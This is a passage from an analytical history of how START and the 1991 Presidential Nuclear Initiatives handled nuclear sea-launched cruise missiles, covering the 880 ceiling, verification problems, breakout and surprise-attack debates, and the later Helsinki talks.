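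The ceiling was also too high to affect American plans. The navy had planned to build 758 TLAM-Ns, 122 fewer than it could now deploy. The real margin was wider, because a navy always has some missiles in storage or under repair. The United States had actually acquired well under half as many TLAM-Ns as the ceiling allowed.

The U.S. government acknowledged in its analysis for the Senate that 880 was larger than "any current or planned U.S. inventory", and OTA thought the number would not have constrained either side's programme. Moscow had accepted a ceiling more than twice the 400 it proposed in 1988, on weaker terms and without any limit on conventional missiles.

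The American promise to stay below 880 may still have had some value for Soviet planners, who had to consider Huisken's worst case of more than 2,000 nuclear missiles on American submarines. It made so large a force seem less likely, but only if the planners believed it, since they could not check what was in the torpedo rooms.

### What "politically binding" meant

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a legally binding commitment obliges each party to comply and gives each party the right to enforce it under international law. International law does not govern political commitments, and there are no rules for complying with, changing or withdrawing from one. A government can abandon a political commitment without legal penalty, but until it does, it has given its word, and the other side has reason to care whether it complies. A government that breaks its word can expect "an appropriate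 political response".

The SLCM declarations were easier to abandon than the treaty. The United States held that a party could withdraw from START only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A government needed no such reason to abandon the declarations. It could also stop complying if its rival did, because each side had made its promise on the understanding that the other would do the same.

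Negotiators used such promises for other weapons they wanted to keep out of the treaty. The United States made a politically binding statement that it had no plans to equip its B-2 bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles until it had tested one from the aircraft. In a separate declaration, the Soviet Union promised to keep no more than 300 Backfire bombers in its air force and 200 in its navy, and not to give them intercontinental range.

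The two governments' SLCM declarations were non-binding and left out monitoring. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that governments often make such choices. International law offers few ways to enforce any agreement, so governments already struggle to make their promises believable, and these choices make the promises even less believable.

The high ceiling largely explains why the two sides settled for declarations without legal guarantees or inspectors. A government that plans to deploy fewer than 758 missiles gains nothing by secretly deploying 900, so its rival has little reason to insist on either. A ceiling of 200 would have required real cuts and given each side a reason to suspect the other of avoiding them.

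The lack of monitoring probably mattered more than the lack of legal force. If the declarations had been part of the treaty but without inspections, the Soviet government could have complained of a breach under international law, but it would have been no better able to detect one. OTA expected both sides to monitor unilateral promises with their satellites, but a count of American launchers would have come out far above 880.

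### Why the Senate did not vote on them

The US Senate had to approve START before the president could ratify it, but the administration sent the Senate the declarations only for information, even though they contained a numerical limit on American weapons. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act prohibits any action that would "obligate" the United States to disarm, or to reduce or limit its armaments, unless the action is taken under the president's treaty-making power or Congress passes further legislation. The administration argued that the declarations did not obligate the country in this sense because they were not legally binding.

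The argument is consistent, but it has the odd result that Congress has less say over an arms control promise when the president makes it less binding. Little was at stake in this case because the ceiling was above the navy's plans, but a president could have used the same reasoning to announce a ceiling of zero.

Senators examined the arrangement during their review of the treaty. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) lists it among the cases in which verification concerns "were sacrificed" to give American military programmes more security or flexibility. The committee pointed out that the United States had insisted on keeping SLCM limits out of START, which also excluded the missiles from inspection.

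The armed forces were content with the result. In a statement to the committee on 29 July 1992, the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it and the chairman had "little military concern about SLCM monitoring". It repeated the two official American objections to a limit and added a third, that keeping American SLCMs, especially the conventional ones used in the 1991 Gulf War, was more important than any threat from Russian SLCMs.

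As a third reason, the Joint Staff said openly that the United States was ahead in cruise missile technology and that American negotiators had "effectively protected" that lead. If Soviet missiles caused so little concern, the difficulty of counting missiles cannot have been the only obstacle to a limit.

This evidence may not fully reflect American thinking during the talks, because the Soviet Union collapsed between the end of the talks and the hearing. The committee wrote that its confidence in American monitoring depended heavily on the reduced threat, and that it would have been much more worried about cheating if the Soviet Union were still united and aggressive. Officials in 1989 may well have been more anxious about hidden missiles than the Joint Staff was in 1992. But the Joint Staff described the American position as consistent throughout the negotiations, and the navy certainly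 wanted to protect its conventional Tomahawks before the collapse.

### Two views of the compromise

According to OTA, American analysts disagreed about the value of the declarations. Some thought the two governments were merely sidestepping differences that would otherwise have prevented a START agreement. Others saw some value in the declarations because they would reduce the secrecy around the Soviet SLCM programme.

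There is good evidence for the first view. The governments had not agreed on whether the missiles were strategic or on how to verify a limit, and they postponed the question of verification indefinitely. The two sides' accounts of the agreement also differ. Nazarkin, the chief Soviet negotiator, writes that the Americans agreed to limit SLCMs, though outside the treaty. The American analysis emphasises that the United States was unwilling to accept any limit on them in the treaty. Both descriptions are accurate, and each government could present the result at home as consistent with its own position.

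The political scientist Charles Lipson offers a general explanation of such arrangements in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). He argues that governments use treaties to make their promises more believable, because a treaty puts a country's reputation at stake. Informal agreements are more ambiguous, and he thinks governments choose them for that reason. They can avoid a visible national pledge and the political obstacles to ratification, reach an agreement quickly and quietly, and change or abandon it later. He thinks informal agreements can still cover important subjects, such as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

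Two of these reasons, speed and secrecy, do not fit the SLCM declarations well. The negotiators had argued about SLCMs for years, the presidents announced the ceiling at a summit, and more than a year passed before the two sides exchanged the final texts. The desire to avoid ratification fits only in part, because START itself still had to go to the Senate. But keeping SLCMs out of the treaty meant the administration did not have to ask senators to approve a limit it had called unverifiable.

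Flexibility explains the declarations better, since each government could revise its figures every year. OTA noted that the United States would be free to change its programme if its security needs or the Soviet force changed. Ambiguity is the best explanation, because the Soviets got a number and the word "binding" while the Americans could still maintain that START did not limit their missiles.

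An informal agreement can also hide an inequality. Koremenos (2011) quotes Cogan's argument that governments use informal agreements to allow for differences in power and interests that they cannot acknowledge formally. The SLCM declarations used the same wording, but the Americans had better missiles and many more ships to carry them. Both sides had the same ceiling, and it was higher than either planned to deploy, so the American advantage remained and neither government had to admit it.

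Lipson's reasons are plausible, but twenty years after his article appeared, Koremenos wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody had systematically tested them or similar arguments by other scholars. This single case cannot test them either, because a list of several reasons will usually contain at least one that fits.

The second view, that the declarations would reduce secrecy, also has some merit, though mostly from the American side's perspective. The US Navy's plans for the Tomahawk were already widely known, partly because Congress had to pay for them, while much less was public about the Soviet programme. Washington would receive Moscow's plans for the next five years, a list of the classes that could carry the missiles, and a yearly count of shorter-range missiles that only the Soviets had.

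The other side could not have relied much on these figures. A government that declared 880 every year would have stayed within the ceiling and revealed almost nothing about what it intended to deploy. If it declared 100 and deployed 300, the other side would have had little chance of finding out. The list of ship classes was the most useful part of the declarations, because satellites could at least check whether those ships existed and count them.

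## What the omission did to the nuclear balance, 1990–1993

The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to deploy no more than 880 nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, equal to about 15 per cent of the 6,000 warheads START allowed each side. The actual forces were much smaller. *Long-range Nuclear Cruise Missiles and Stability* (Lewis and Postol, 1992) lists 337 nuclear Tomahawks and perhaps 100 Soviet SS-N-21s.

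The same number of uncounted missiles matters more as the counted forces shrink. On 3 January 1993 George H. W. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II, which set a limit of 3,500 warheads for each side but never came into force. New START, signed in 2010, allowed 1,550 and again left out SLCMs. The table shows the missiles as a percentage of each treaty's warhead limit.

| Warhead limit | Full ceiling of 880 | 337 nuclear Tomahawks | 100 SS-N-21s |
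|---|---|---|---|
| START: 6,000 | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| START II: 3,500 | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| New START: 1,550 | 57% | 22% | 6% |

The last row is hypothetical, because both navies had taken the missiles off their ships long before 2010. It also overstates how much the missiles would have mattered. New START counts each nuclear-capable bomber as one warhead (Defense One, 2017), so a side with 1,550 counted warheads could actually have many more.

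The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected the same trend. It thought that a few tens or even hundreds of hidden SLCMs might not be alarming next to the 3,000 to 3,500 warheads planned for START II, especially now that the Cold War was over. But much deeper cuts would probably require a formal agreement on SLCMs. The need would be greater if more nuclear powers acquired long-range SLCMs, since promises between Washington and Moscow would not bind them.

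### A larger undercount inside the treaty

START left room for more uncounted warheads on bombers than the declarations allowed at sea. Under the treaty's bomber discount, 150 American aircraft could each carry up to ten more cruise missiles than the treaty counted, or 1,500 in all, and 180 Soviet aircraft could each carry up to eight more, or 1,440. Both totals are more than 60 per cent above the declarations' limit of 880 sea-launched missiles.

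These figures were the most the rules allowed, and the United States did not expect to have 150 such bombers. In *Making A Virtue of Necessity*, Norris and Cochran (1990) calculated that it could keep all 1,600 of its operational air-launched cruise missiles on 95 bombers, which would count as 950 warheads. The treaty would leave the other 650 missiles uncounted, nearly twice the number of nuclear Tomahawks. The undercount was even larger for a bomber carrying 24 bombs and short-range missiles, because the whole bomber counted as one warhead.

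The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) puts the actual totals at about 8,500 warheads for the United States and about 6,500 for the former Soviet side when both are at START's counted limit of 6,000. The American excess of 2,500 over the limit was nearly three times the SLCM ceiling. The real cuts would be 35 and 41 per cent, not the 50 per cent that officials had often advertised.

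A weapon could therefore be covered by the treaty without being tightly limited, but START let each side work out how large the undercount could be. It limited the number of bombers and the number of cruise missiles each could be equipped to carry, and it allowed inspectors to visit the bases. A Soviet planner who distrusted the official figure could multiply the number of bombers by 20 to get the maximum number of missiles. For the Tomahawks, he had only an American promise and a count of ships whose launchers might hold many kinds of weapons.

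Counting the bombers also made it possible to correct the discount later. START II replaced the fixed numbers with the number of weapons each type of bomber was equipped to carry. Each side would have to exhibit one bomber of every type within 180 days, and the Americans would have to let Russian inspectors see the B-2's weapon bays, which START had kept closed to them. START contained no figure for SLCMs that could be corrected in the same way.

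Norris and Cochran attributed the bomber discount to negotiators using "alleged verification difficulties" to protect military programmes. Another explanation comes from the theory of strategic stability, which holds that the most dangerous weapons are those that reward a country for striking first. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, so it makes sense to restrict it less than a ballistic missile that arrives in minutes. Supporters of the nuclear Tomahawk used the same argument, but it depended on the other side detecting a slow missile as it approached.

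### A surprise attack with a few missiles

OTA described a worst case, a "leading-edge" attack, in which the total number of missiles hardly matters. Submarines near the American coast would fire a few tens of SLCMs at command centres and communications sites. If these strikes delayed or weakened the American response, a much larger nuclear attack would follow. Thirty missiles would equal half a per cent of START's limit of 6,000 warheads. By contrast, OTA thought the Soviet navy would need hundreds or thousands of SLCMs for a useful reserve force or to attack American missile silos and bomber bases.

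Many military analysts doubted that such an attack could work. Several submarines would probably have to reach their launch points undetected and coordinate their launches. The United States would then have to fail to detect the missiles throughout their flight, which would take about an hour from 500 miles away. A ballistic missile would arrive much sooner, so it seems better suited to a surprise attack.

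Lewis and Postol answered that the hour's flight would help the United States only if the missiles were detected. American systems for detecting ballistic missiles were very reliable, but cruise missiles might arrive unnoticed. Lewis and Postol thought the best hope might be to detect the vessel or aircraft carrying the missiles, or the launch itself. A new American air surveillance system was to rely mainly on a radar network with a range of up to 3,300 kilometres, which bounced its signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. The US Air Force had planned 12 sectors at a cost of $2.6 billion. It finished six, on the east and west coasts, and then shut them down or ran them only part of the time.

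Even the complete network would have struggled to find cruise missiles. At night it often had to use its lowest frequencies, with wavelengths of up to 60 metres, which reflect poorly from an object as short as a Tomahawk. Lewis and Postol estimated that the missile's radar cross-section would then be less than a hundredth of a square metre. The Air Force tested the radar against small drones in 1988, and early reports were encouraging, but it later dropped cruise missile detection as a goal because the improvements would have cost too much.

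Lewis and Postol concluded that a small, undetected attack could destroy a country's entire bomber force on the ground. It might also damage the command system badly enough to prevent the country from launching its land-based missiles before they came under attack. Two or three submarines carrying missiles with a range of 3,000 kilometres could cover essentially the whole United States.

This is a good reply to the objection about flight time, but coordination would still be a problem. The first nuclear explosion would end the surprise, so missiles flying different distances would have to arrive at nearly the same time. The attacker would also have to deal with ballistic missile submarines at sea, which can survive without warning. START II would have allowed up to 1,750 warheads on submarines. If half were at sea, 875 would survive an attack on every port and airfield. Destroying command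 centres might delay the order to use them, but the attacker would have to gamble on it never arriving.

The disagreement was partly about how long good relations would last. By 1992 the United States had taken its bombers off alert and ended round-the-clock flights by an airborne command post and by the aircraft that relayed messages to submarines. OTA took these steps as evidence that a surprise attack had become less of a worry. But the steps also left the bombers and the command system more exposed to the kind of attack Lewis and Postol had described. The two physicists argued that a warning network takes many years to build and that a government improvising one in a crisis might get dangerous false alarms, a concern that applies even if nobody in Moscow was considering an attack in 1992.

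The Soviet Union may have been the more vulnerable side. The United States had more long-range SLCMs and better submarines, and most Soviet territory was within the missiles' range. OTA listed fear of a short-warning attack and the threat to an expensive air defence system among the possible reasons for Moscow's preoccupation with Tomahawks. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, however, Soviet negotiators had worried more about the fast Pershing II than about the slow ground-launched cruise missile. The Soviets may have feared the sea-launched version more than the ground-launched one because they had difficulty tracking the submarines that carried it.

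A lower ceiling would not have solved this problem, because even a limit of 100 would have left more than enough for an attack with a few tens of missiles.

### Breakout from stored missiles

A navy could also stay below the limit of 880 for years, build up a stock of missiles on land and then load them quickly. Arms controllers call this breakout. The whole fleet could not rearm at once, because ships at sea or on exercises might not be available for days or weeks. OTA thought no treaty could prevent breakout. Inspections and data exchanges might make preparations easier to notice, and a limit on ships or launchers would reduce the value of a large secret stock.

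No navy could deploy more missiles than it had stored or more than its launchers could hold. For the US Navy, the launcher limit was very high. The 55 submarines then able to fire Tomahawks could have carried 1,100 at 20 each, Huisken's figure for a full load. A single 61-cell launcher on each of the 39 guided-missile destroyers in the planned surface fleet would have added 2,379 cells. A navy would be reluctant to approach these totals, because every nuclear missile would displace a torpedo, a conventional Tomahawk or a missile needed for the ship's defence.

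For the United States, the stock of about 350 missiles was the tighter limit. Increasing it would not have been especially expensive. OTA put the production cost of a nuclear Tomahawk at about $1 million without its warhead, so the 530 more needed to reach 880 would have cost around $530 million. START did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed from other weapons, and Norris and Cochran expected these retirements to release enough plutonium and enriched uranium to make further production unnecessary. But Congress would have had to approve the money for more missiles, so a large build-up would have been hard to hide.

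The upper bound on the Soviet force was less certain because, although few submarines carried the SS-N-21, the navy could have adapted others. According to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, the greater concern was Soviet missiles with interchangeable warheads, which offered a substantial breakout capability. Most of these were anti-ship missiles with ranges below 600 kilometres. Fitted with nuclear warheads, they would have threatened American ports and aircraft carriers but not counted toward the limit of 880.

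Either side could also add weapons other than SLCMs in a crisis. *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (The Washington Post, 1990) reported that American nuclear reserves typically equalled 10 to 15 per cent of deployed weapons. The US Navy practised reloading its submarines from civilian ports, and the Pentagon had a secret plan, "Operation Buggywhip", for reloading its bombers. At the 8,500 warheads expected under START, such reserves would total 850 to 1,275. A Soviet planner worried about breakout therefore had to consider a reserve of bomber and submarine weapons about as large as the whole SLCM ceiling.

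### Did the limits push competition out to sea?

The historian John Maurer argues that American governments used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to cooperate. His article *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the pursuit of advantage from disarmament and stability, and shows how a single treaty can serve all three aims. A government seeking an advantage can ask for stricter limits on its rival, or it can propose equal limits on weapons that matter more to the rival, which are easier to present as fair.

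START fits this account well. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, notes that the treaty forced the Soviet Union to dismantle half its heavy missiles and cut its total throw-weight by nearly half. The United States had no heavy missiles and was already below the throw-weight limit. It also pressed for generous rules for bombers, where it had the advantage. NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarises his advice to later American governments, whose first rule is to avoid limits on technologies in which the United States has a decisive lead. In 1992 the Joint Staff told the Senate that negotiators had protected the American lead in cruise missiles, which seems close to an application of that rule.

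This is good evidence that the United States wanted to keep SLCMs free of limits, but not that START made the navy want more of them. To show that, one would need to find a programme that grew because the treaty had closed off an alternative.

Maurer comes closest to making that claim about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He writes that because the treaty limited only land-based missiles, the United States made rapid progress on those launched from aircraft and ships. But the dates do not fit this very well. The nuclear Tomahawk had reached the fleet by 1984, and the Air Force completed its main deployment of air-launched cruise missiles in 1987, the year the treaty was signed. The treaty did give Admiral Mustin a new argument for keeping nuclear Tomahawks, since it removed American land-based missiles from Europe. This may have helped protect the programme from cuts,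 but it is not the rapid progress Maurer describes.

The evidence for START is even weaker. The navy's plan for 758 nuclear Tomahawks dates from before the presidents agreed on the ceiling in June 1990, and the navy acquired fewer than half that number. In September 1991, eight weeks after signing START, Bush ordered the missiles off American ships. The navy wanted its large and growing force of conventional Tomahawks for regional wars and attacks on ships, regardless of what happened to ballistic missiles.

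Reporting at the time focused mostly on what START would permit. In April 1990 The Washington Post warned that the treaty would allow substantial growth in warheads on bombers and SLCMs. American plans included 1,633 new short-range missiles for bombers and 1,200 to 1,460 advanced cruise missiles, in addition to the 1,584 air-launched cruise missiles already in the arsenal. But the Post added that the two governments' spending plans would set the real limits.

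The Air Force was already scaling back those plans for the advanced cruise missile. It had once intended to deploy about 3,000 air-launched cruise missiles of both types. By 1990, Norris and Cochran thought it could fit at most about 1,900 on the bombers still assigned to carry them, because it had retired some B-52s, moved others to conventional missions and dropped plans to put the missiles on the B-1B. Smaller budgets and the treaty also helped to restrain the programme. Although the treaty's counting rule was generous, each cruise missile bomber still used up ten of the 6,000 warheads allowed.

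Norris and Cochran still expected competition to continue in a different form. START banned few new designs, and nearly all the weapons it would remove were old and already due for retirement. They predicted that the armed forces would respond to lower numbers by asking for more capable weapons. They also thought leaving modernisation open would help win military support for the treaty. The need for that support may explain the treatment of SLCMs better than the idea that limits pushed competition out to sea, because the navy already had a weapon it valued and leaving it alone made START easier for the armed forces to accept.

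### When the gap was tolerable

In the early 1990s, the two sides had so many other warheads that a few hundred SLCMs could not greatly change what either could destroy. Secretly doubling the force of about 100 SS-N-21s would have added less than 2 per cent to the 6,500 actual warheads expected on the former Soviet side under START. The same deception would have mattered more at the much lower levels OTA had in mind.

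The number of SLCMs also had practical limits, though the promised ceiling of 880 was probably the least important of them. Congress controlled the American programme, and both navies needed their launchers for other weapons. Severe budget shortages were forcing Moscow to cut at least some of its military programmes. These limits could loosen if budgets recovered or a navy gave nuclear missiles more of its launchers, and neither government had agreed to inspections that would reveal the change.

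Large arsenals and a cap on numbers gave little protection against a surprise attack with a few tens of missiles. Each side needed forces that could survive an attack that came without warning, and a way to send them orders afterwards. American ballistic missile submarines were more likely to survive than Soviet ones, because the United States was ahead in anti-submarine warfare. Moscow therefore had more reason than Washington to worry about the uncounted missiles, even in the years when they seemed least dangerous.

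## The missiles leave the ships without inspection, 1991–2009

On 27 September 1991, eight weeks after he signed START, George H. W. Bush ordered every nuclear Tomahawk off American ships and submarines. The American and Soviet governments had argued for years about limits on sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) before settling on a ceiling of 880, more than either planned to deploy. Within about a week of each other, both promised to deploy none, and neither asked for inspections.

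The order was part of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, a set of withdrawals that Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced that autumn. Boris Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet pledges for Russia in January 1992 and expanded them somewhat. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, calls the initiatives "reciprocal unilateral commitments". It estimates that they took perhaps 17,000 tactical nuclear weapons out of service, the deepest reductions to date. "Tactical" has no precise definition. It usually means shorter-range weapons for use against enemy forces in one region, but officials generally include nuclear SLCMs, despite their range of about 2,500 kilometres.

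### The August coup and the two announcements

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and for the first day they looked as if they might succeed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, officials in Washington worried that they might have to deal with Cold Warriors in Moscow again. The coup failed, but it made Bush and his advisers reconsider proposals that American arms control experts had discussed for years.

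American officials mainly feared that Moscow might lose control of its weapons. According to OTA, some Soviet republics had announced plans to form their own armed forces, and they might go back on their promise to leave the nuclear weapons on their territory under Moscow's control. The officials worried most about short-range battlefield weapons, because intercontinental missiles and long-range bombers were fewer and less widely scattered, and Moscow had already announced a review of who had authority over them.

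Bush consulted almost nobody abroad. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, close allies and the Soviet leadership heard of the plan only at the most senior level, hours before the speech. Bush sent letters that morning, then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Yeltsin. He asked for their reactions, but there was no time for detailed discussion.

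According to Koch, only two parts of the initiative depended on a Soviet response: a proposed dialogue between the two governments and a formal agreement, which became START II. The naval withdrawal was therefore unconditional, although Bush expected Moscow to match it. In the July declarations, by contrast, each government had promised to stay below 880 missiles only if the other made the same promise.

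Gorbachev answered on 5 October. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* gives 4 October, but the later date has better support. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) reports that Gorbachev telephoned Bush on 5 October to explain the Soviet withdrawals. Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, also summarises the Soviet programme in *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* and gives that day as the start of a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

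Gorbachev promised to remove all nuclear SLCMs from Soviet ships and submarines. The programme in the diary also called for eliminating the nuclear warheads of tactical missiles and artillery by 2000 and cutting the armed forces by 700,000 people in five years. A special committee would bring Soviet ministries together with Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to oversee the work, which suggests that Moscow, too, thought it needed the republics' cooperation.

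Five days later, on 10 October, the National Security Council's *Nuclear Initiatives Discussion Paper* (1991) outlined the Soviet proposals for a meeting that afternoon, where American officials were to decide how to respond to each.

### What went ashore

Bush's order treated different weapons differently. The table follows OTA's account.

| Weapons | Bush's decision |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Tomahawks | Remove from all ships and submarines and store in the United States |
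| Nuclear depth charges and bombs for naval aircraft | Withdraw, then store, dismantle or destroy, depending partly on age |
| Nuclear artillery shells and Lance short-range missiles | Destroy, or withdraw to storage in the United States |
| Nuclear bombs stored on land for aircraft based overseas | No change |
| Conventional Tomahawks | No change |

The navy therefore kept its stock of about 350 nuclear Tomahawks. The Soviets indicated they would store their SLCMs too. Neither Bush nor Gorbachev promised to stop producing the missiles or developing new types. Yeltsin made both promises for Russia in January 1992. By the end of May, all the former Soviet republics with nuclear weapons had said they would honour Moscow's arms control commitments. By September, OTA could write that the United States and Russia had removed their nuclear SLCMs from service.

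Vladimir Belous, a retired Russian general, writes in RusNavy's *Issues of SLCM control* that both sides had to keep their nuclear SLCMs in coastal storage. If the stores were close to the piers, a government could put the missiles back on ships in port within hours. Neither side had a right to visit the other's stores or count the missiles in them.

A promise of zero was somewhat easier to check than a ceiling of 880, because a single nuclear missile on a submarine would break the promise but was allowed under the ceiling. This helped Washington more than Moscow. OTA knew of no conventional version of the SS-N-21, so loading one would have looked suspicious. A Soviet analyst who saw a Tomahawk loaded onto an American submarine would have learned very little, because the navy still had hundreds of conventional ones.

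### Why Bush accepted a promise he could not verify

American officials had refused to limit SLCMs in START partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a limit. Verification was no easier in September 1991 than in July, when OTA completed its classified study. But Bush now withdrew the American missiles without proposing special arrangements to check whether the Soviets did the same.

OTA thought the most likely reason for the withdrawals was growing concern about the control and spread of nuclear weapons, and about their unauthorised or accidental use. This concern explains the timing better than anything else. It also helps to explain the lack of inspections, because Moscow had its own reasons to gather its warheads under guard. Secretly leaving some at sea would have exposed it to many of the risks that worried Washington.

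This explains the inclusion of naval weapons less well. OTA thought they posed a problem similar to that of battlefield weapons, but perhaps a smaller one, and American Tomahawks were not at risk of seizure by a breakaway republic. Bush did not explain why he had included naval weapons.

Some analysts suspected that Bush withdrew the missiles because Soviet leaders had long wanted limits on American SLCMs. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, said that the package would give the Soviets an incentive to turn from producing nuclear weapons to building democracy. On this view, the Tomahawk served as something like the bargaining chip that Laird had wanted in 1972, except that Bush gave it up before getting anything in return. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, but it is plausible, because a concession on SLCMs could make it easier for Gorbachev to withdraw the battlefield weapons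 that Washington cared about more.

The missile had also lost much of its military purpose. Admiral Mustin had justified it largely by the prospect of a war with the Warsaw Pact in Europe, and by 1991 the pact no longer existed. The navy cared more about its conventional Tomahawks, which it had just used in the Gulf War and which Bush did not withdraw. The Los Angeles Times reported that Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had argued since the mid-1980s for banning nuclear cruise missiles on ships. Other analysts had long favoured withdrawing naval nuclear weapons because an incident at sea might escalate, and some thought a unilateral decision would be quicker than a treaty.

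But the military case for the missiles had weakened before July, when the United States was still insisting on a ceiling too high to affect its plans. Their loss of military value therefore doesn't explain why Bush changed course in September, though it probably explains why he gave up so little by doing so.

The form of the withdrawal also suited the navy. Its main objections to a limit were that a treaty might bring Soviet inspectors aboard American submarines or restrict conventional Tomahawks. Bush's unilateral order avoided both, even though it went far below the agreed ceiling of 880. The navy could keep its nuclear missiles in storage, and the president could send them back to sea without breaking international law.

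In an earlier study of START, OTA had argued that analysts assessing a possible violation should consider not only whether it was technically feasible but also the cost and difficulty of hiding it, the risk of discovery, the military advantage it would bring, and how inclined the other government was to cheat. OTA thought Bush's decision supported this view, since he had evidently judged secret SLCMs to be relatively unimportant.

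Several changes in the Soviet Union supported that judgement. After the coup, news of a hidden missile force was more likely to leak from the armed forces or to an increasingly independent press. The Communist Party had collapsed, the KGB had lost much of its influence, and new parliaments and independent republics were emerging. Moscow was also desperately short of money and needed Western economic aid. Western governments might tie that aid to military cuts, so hiding missiles would have put it at risk.

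Coe and Vaynman's model of arms agreements gives a rough idea of how much such changes could matter. The table shows how likely the other side must be to detect a secret programme in each period for an agreement without inspectors to hold. It starts with the earlier example, in which a cheater's gain (*G*) was three times what the two sides save by keeping the agreement (*S*), and adds two cases with a smaller gain.

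| Chance that the secret programme succeeds in each period | Detection needed if *G* = 3*S* | Detection needed if *G* = 1.2*S* | Detection needed if *G* = *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 30% | 86% | 9% | 0% |

These values are only illustrations, and nobody knows what *G* and *S* were in 1991. But the end of the Cold War plausibly lowered *G* and raised *S*. A monitoring system that had been far too weak for a hostile relationship could then be good enough, even with the same satellites and missiles.

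The argument is weaker for the small surprise attack that Lewis and Postol feared. A few tens of hidden missiles could be enough for that, so anyone who judged that cheating would do little harm also had to judge that nobody in Moscow wanted to attack. The withdrawal did make such an attack harder if both navies kept their word, because submarines would no longer patrol with these missiles on board and an attacker would first have to load them without anyone noticing.

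The coup best explains when Bush acted. The best explanation for why he could do without verification is that the United States gave up little by withdrawing the missiles. The episode also weakens the earlier American argument about verification. Limits on SLCMs were difficult to verify, as OTA had shown, but that difficulty stopped being decisive once the administration no longer much wanted the missiles and could give them up without admitting inspectors.

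### The annual declarations

The first annual declarations of planned SLCM deployments were due when START came into force in December 1994. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, written earlier for the Senate, Washington expected to declare zero as soon as the navy had finished carrying out Bush's order. It also expected zeros in the Soviet declaration and in the separate Soviet report on shorter-range nuclear missiles.

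This is good evidence of what the two governments expected to declare, but it does not establish what they declared after 1994. The report on shorter-range missiles and the lists of ships were confidential, but the analysis mentions no such restriction on the main yearly figure, so the two governments may have been free to publish it.

Each side would have learned slightly more from repeated declarations of zero than from the withdrawals alone. Every declaration covered the next five years, so a zero in 1994 would have meant that a government had no plans to return the missiles to sea before the end of the decade, though it could still have revised the figure a year later.

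Under the treaty, the two sides dealt with much smaller matters in far more detail. START had created a joint commission to settle problems with inspections, and the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) records some of the issues raised there. Russian inspectors had noticed a model of an old Poseidon missile at a naval museum in Washington. It had stood there since 1980, but the Americans had forgotten to put it on the list of missiles on static display, and they promised to add it. The Americans had complained that some of the Russian aircraft carrying inspectors were not equipped for passengers.

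In May 1996, the United States told the commission that it had 26 first stages from the obsolete Minuteman I missile and had put stickers on them to help inspectors tell them from later models. It also gave notice that it would leave some sealant off the covers over the weapon attachment points on its B-1B bombers. The American statements from the sessions of December 1995 and May and October 1996 contain no figures for SLCMs, as would be expected, since the SLCM declarations were outside the treaty and the commission had no responsibility for them. The two governments treated the weapons they had agreed to count very differently, so that a Russian inspector could question even a museum exhibit, although nobody had the right to ask to see a Tomahawk in storage.

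### Helsinki and the talks that never produced a treaty

Russia tried to bring SLCMs back into formal negotiations. In Helsinki in March 1997, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed on the outline of a third treaty, START III, that would limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads. According to Belous, they also agreed, at Russia's insistence, that the talks should cover reducing and controlling SLCMs. He was writing twelve years later and wanted such controls himself, so he may overstate how firm the commitment was.

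In their joint statement of 21 March 1997, the presidents promised to begin negotiating START III "once the START II Treaty enters into force". *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian study by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies written while the talks were still in prospect, explains that many Russians thought START II favoured the United States. Before ratifying it, Moscow wanted some assurance that START III would correct this, but Washington insisted that ratification come first. START II never came into force, and no START III followed.

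The Russian study recommended that Moscow press for the elimination of all nuclear SLCMs and their warheads. Because American agreement seemed unlikely, it proposed a fallback of destroying every warhead that could arm an SLCM. This included the W84 warheads that the United States had taken off its ground-launched Tomahawks under the INF Treaty. The missiles were gone, but the warheads still existed and, according to the study, could be used at sea.

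Moscow would have had difficulty checking even that. Both countries were already dismantling warheads, but neither could watch the other do it. The work involves removing the non-nuclear parts and the tritium containers, taking out and dismantling the two nuclear sections, and sealing the uranium and plutonium parts in canisters. An inspector watching this would learn the warhead's weight, the shape of its parts and how much nuclear material it contained. The same factories also built replacement warheads, so a factory might take in warheads of one type for dismantling while sending out others of the same type for use. The study concluded that direct monitoring was unrealistic, although removing old warheads from the arsenal would at least slow their return.

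SLCMs also seem to have been far from the largest Russian worry. The study examined several possible US force structures under a START III limit of 1,500 and estimated that the Americans could quickly add another 3,300 to 4,100 warheads to their missiles and bombers without using SLCMs. The 350 or so stored Tomahawks would have increased that reserve by about a tenth.

Nuclear SLCMs might have mattered more if the two sides had taken their ballistic missiles off alert, which some experts favoured to prevent accidental launches. The ballistic missiles would then have taken longer to launch, and according to the study, this would have made bombers, nuclear SLCMs and precise conventional weapons more useful for a first strike. This was a reasonable concern for Russia, which relied heavily on land-based missiles and expected to have less money than the United States to restore its forces to readiness.

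### Doubts about the withdrawals

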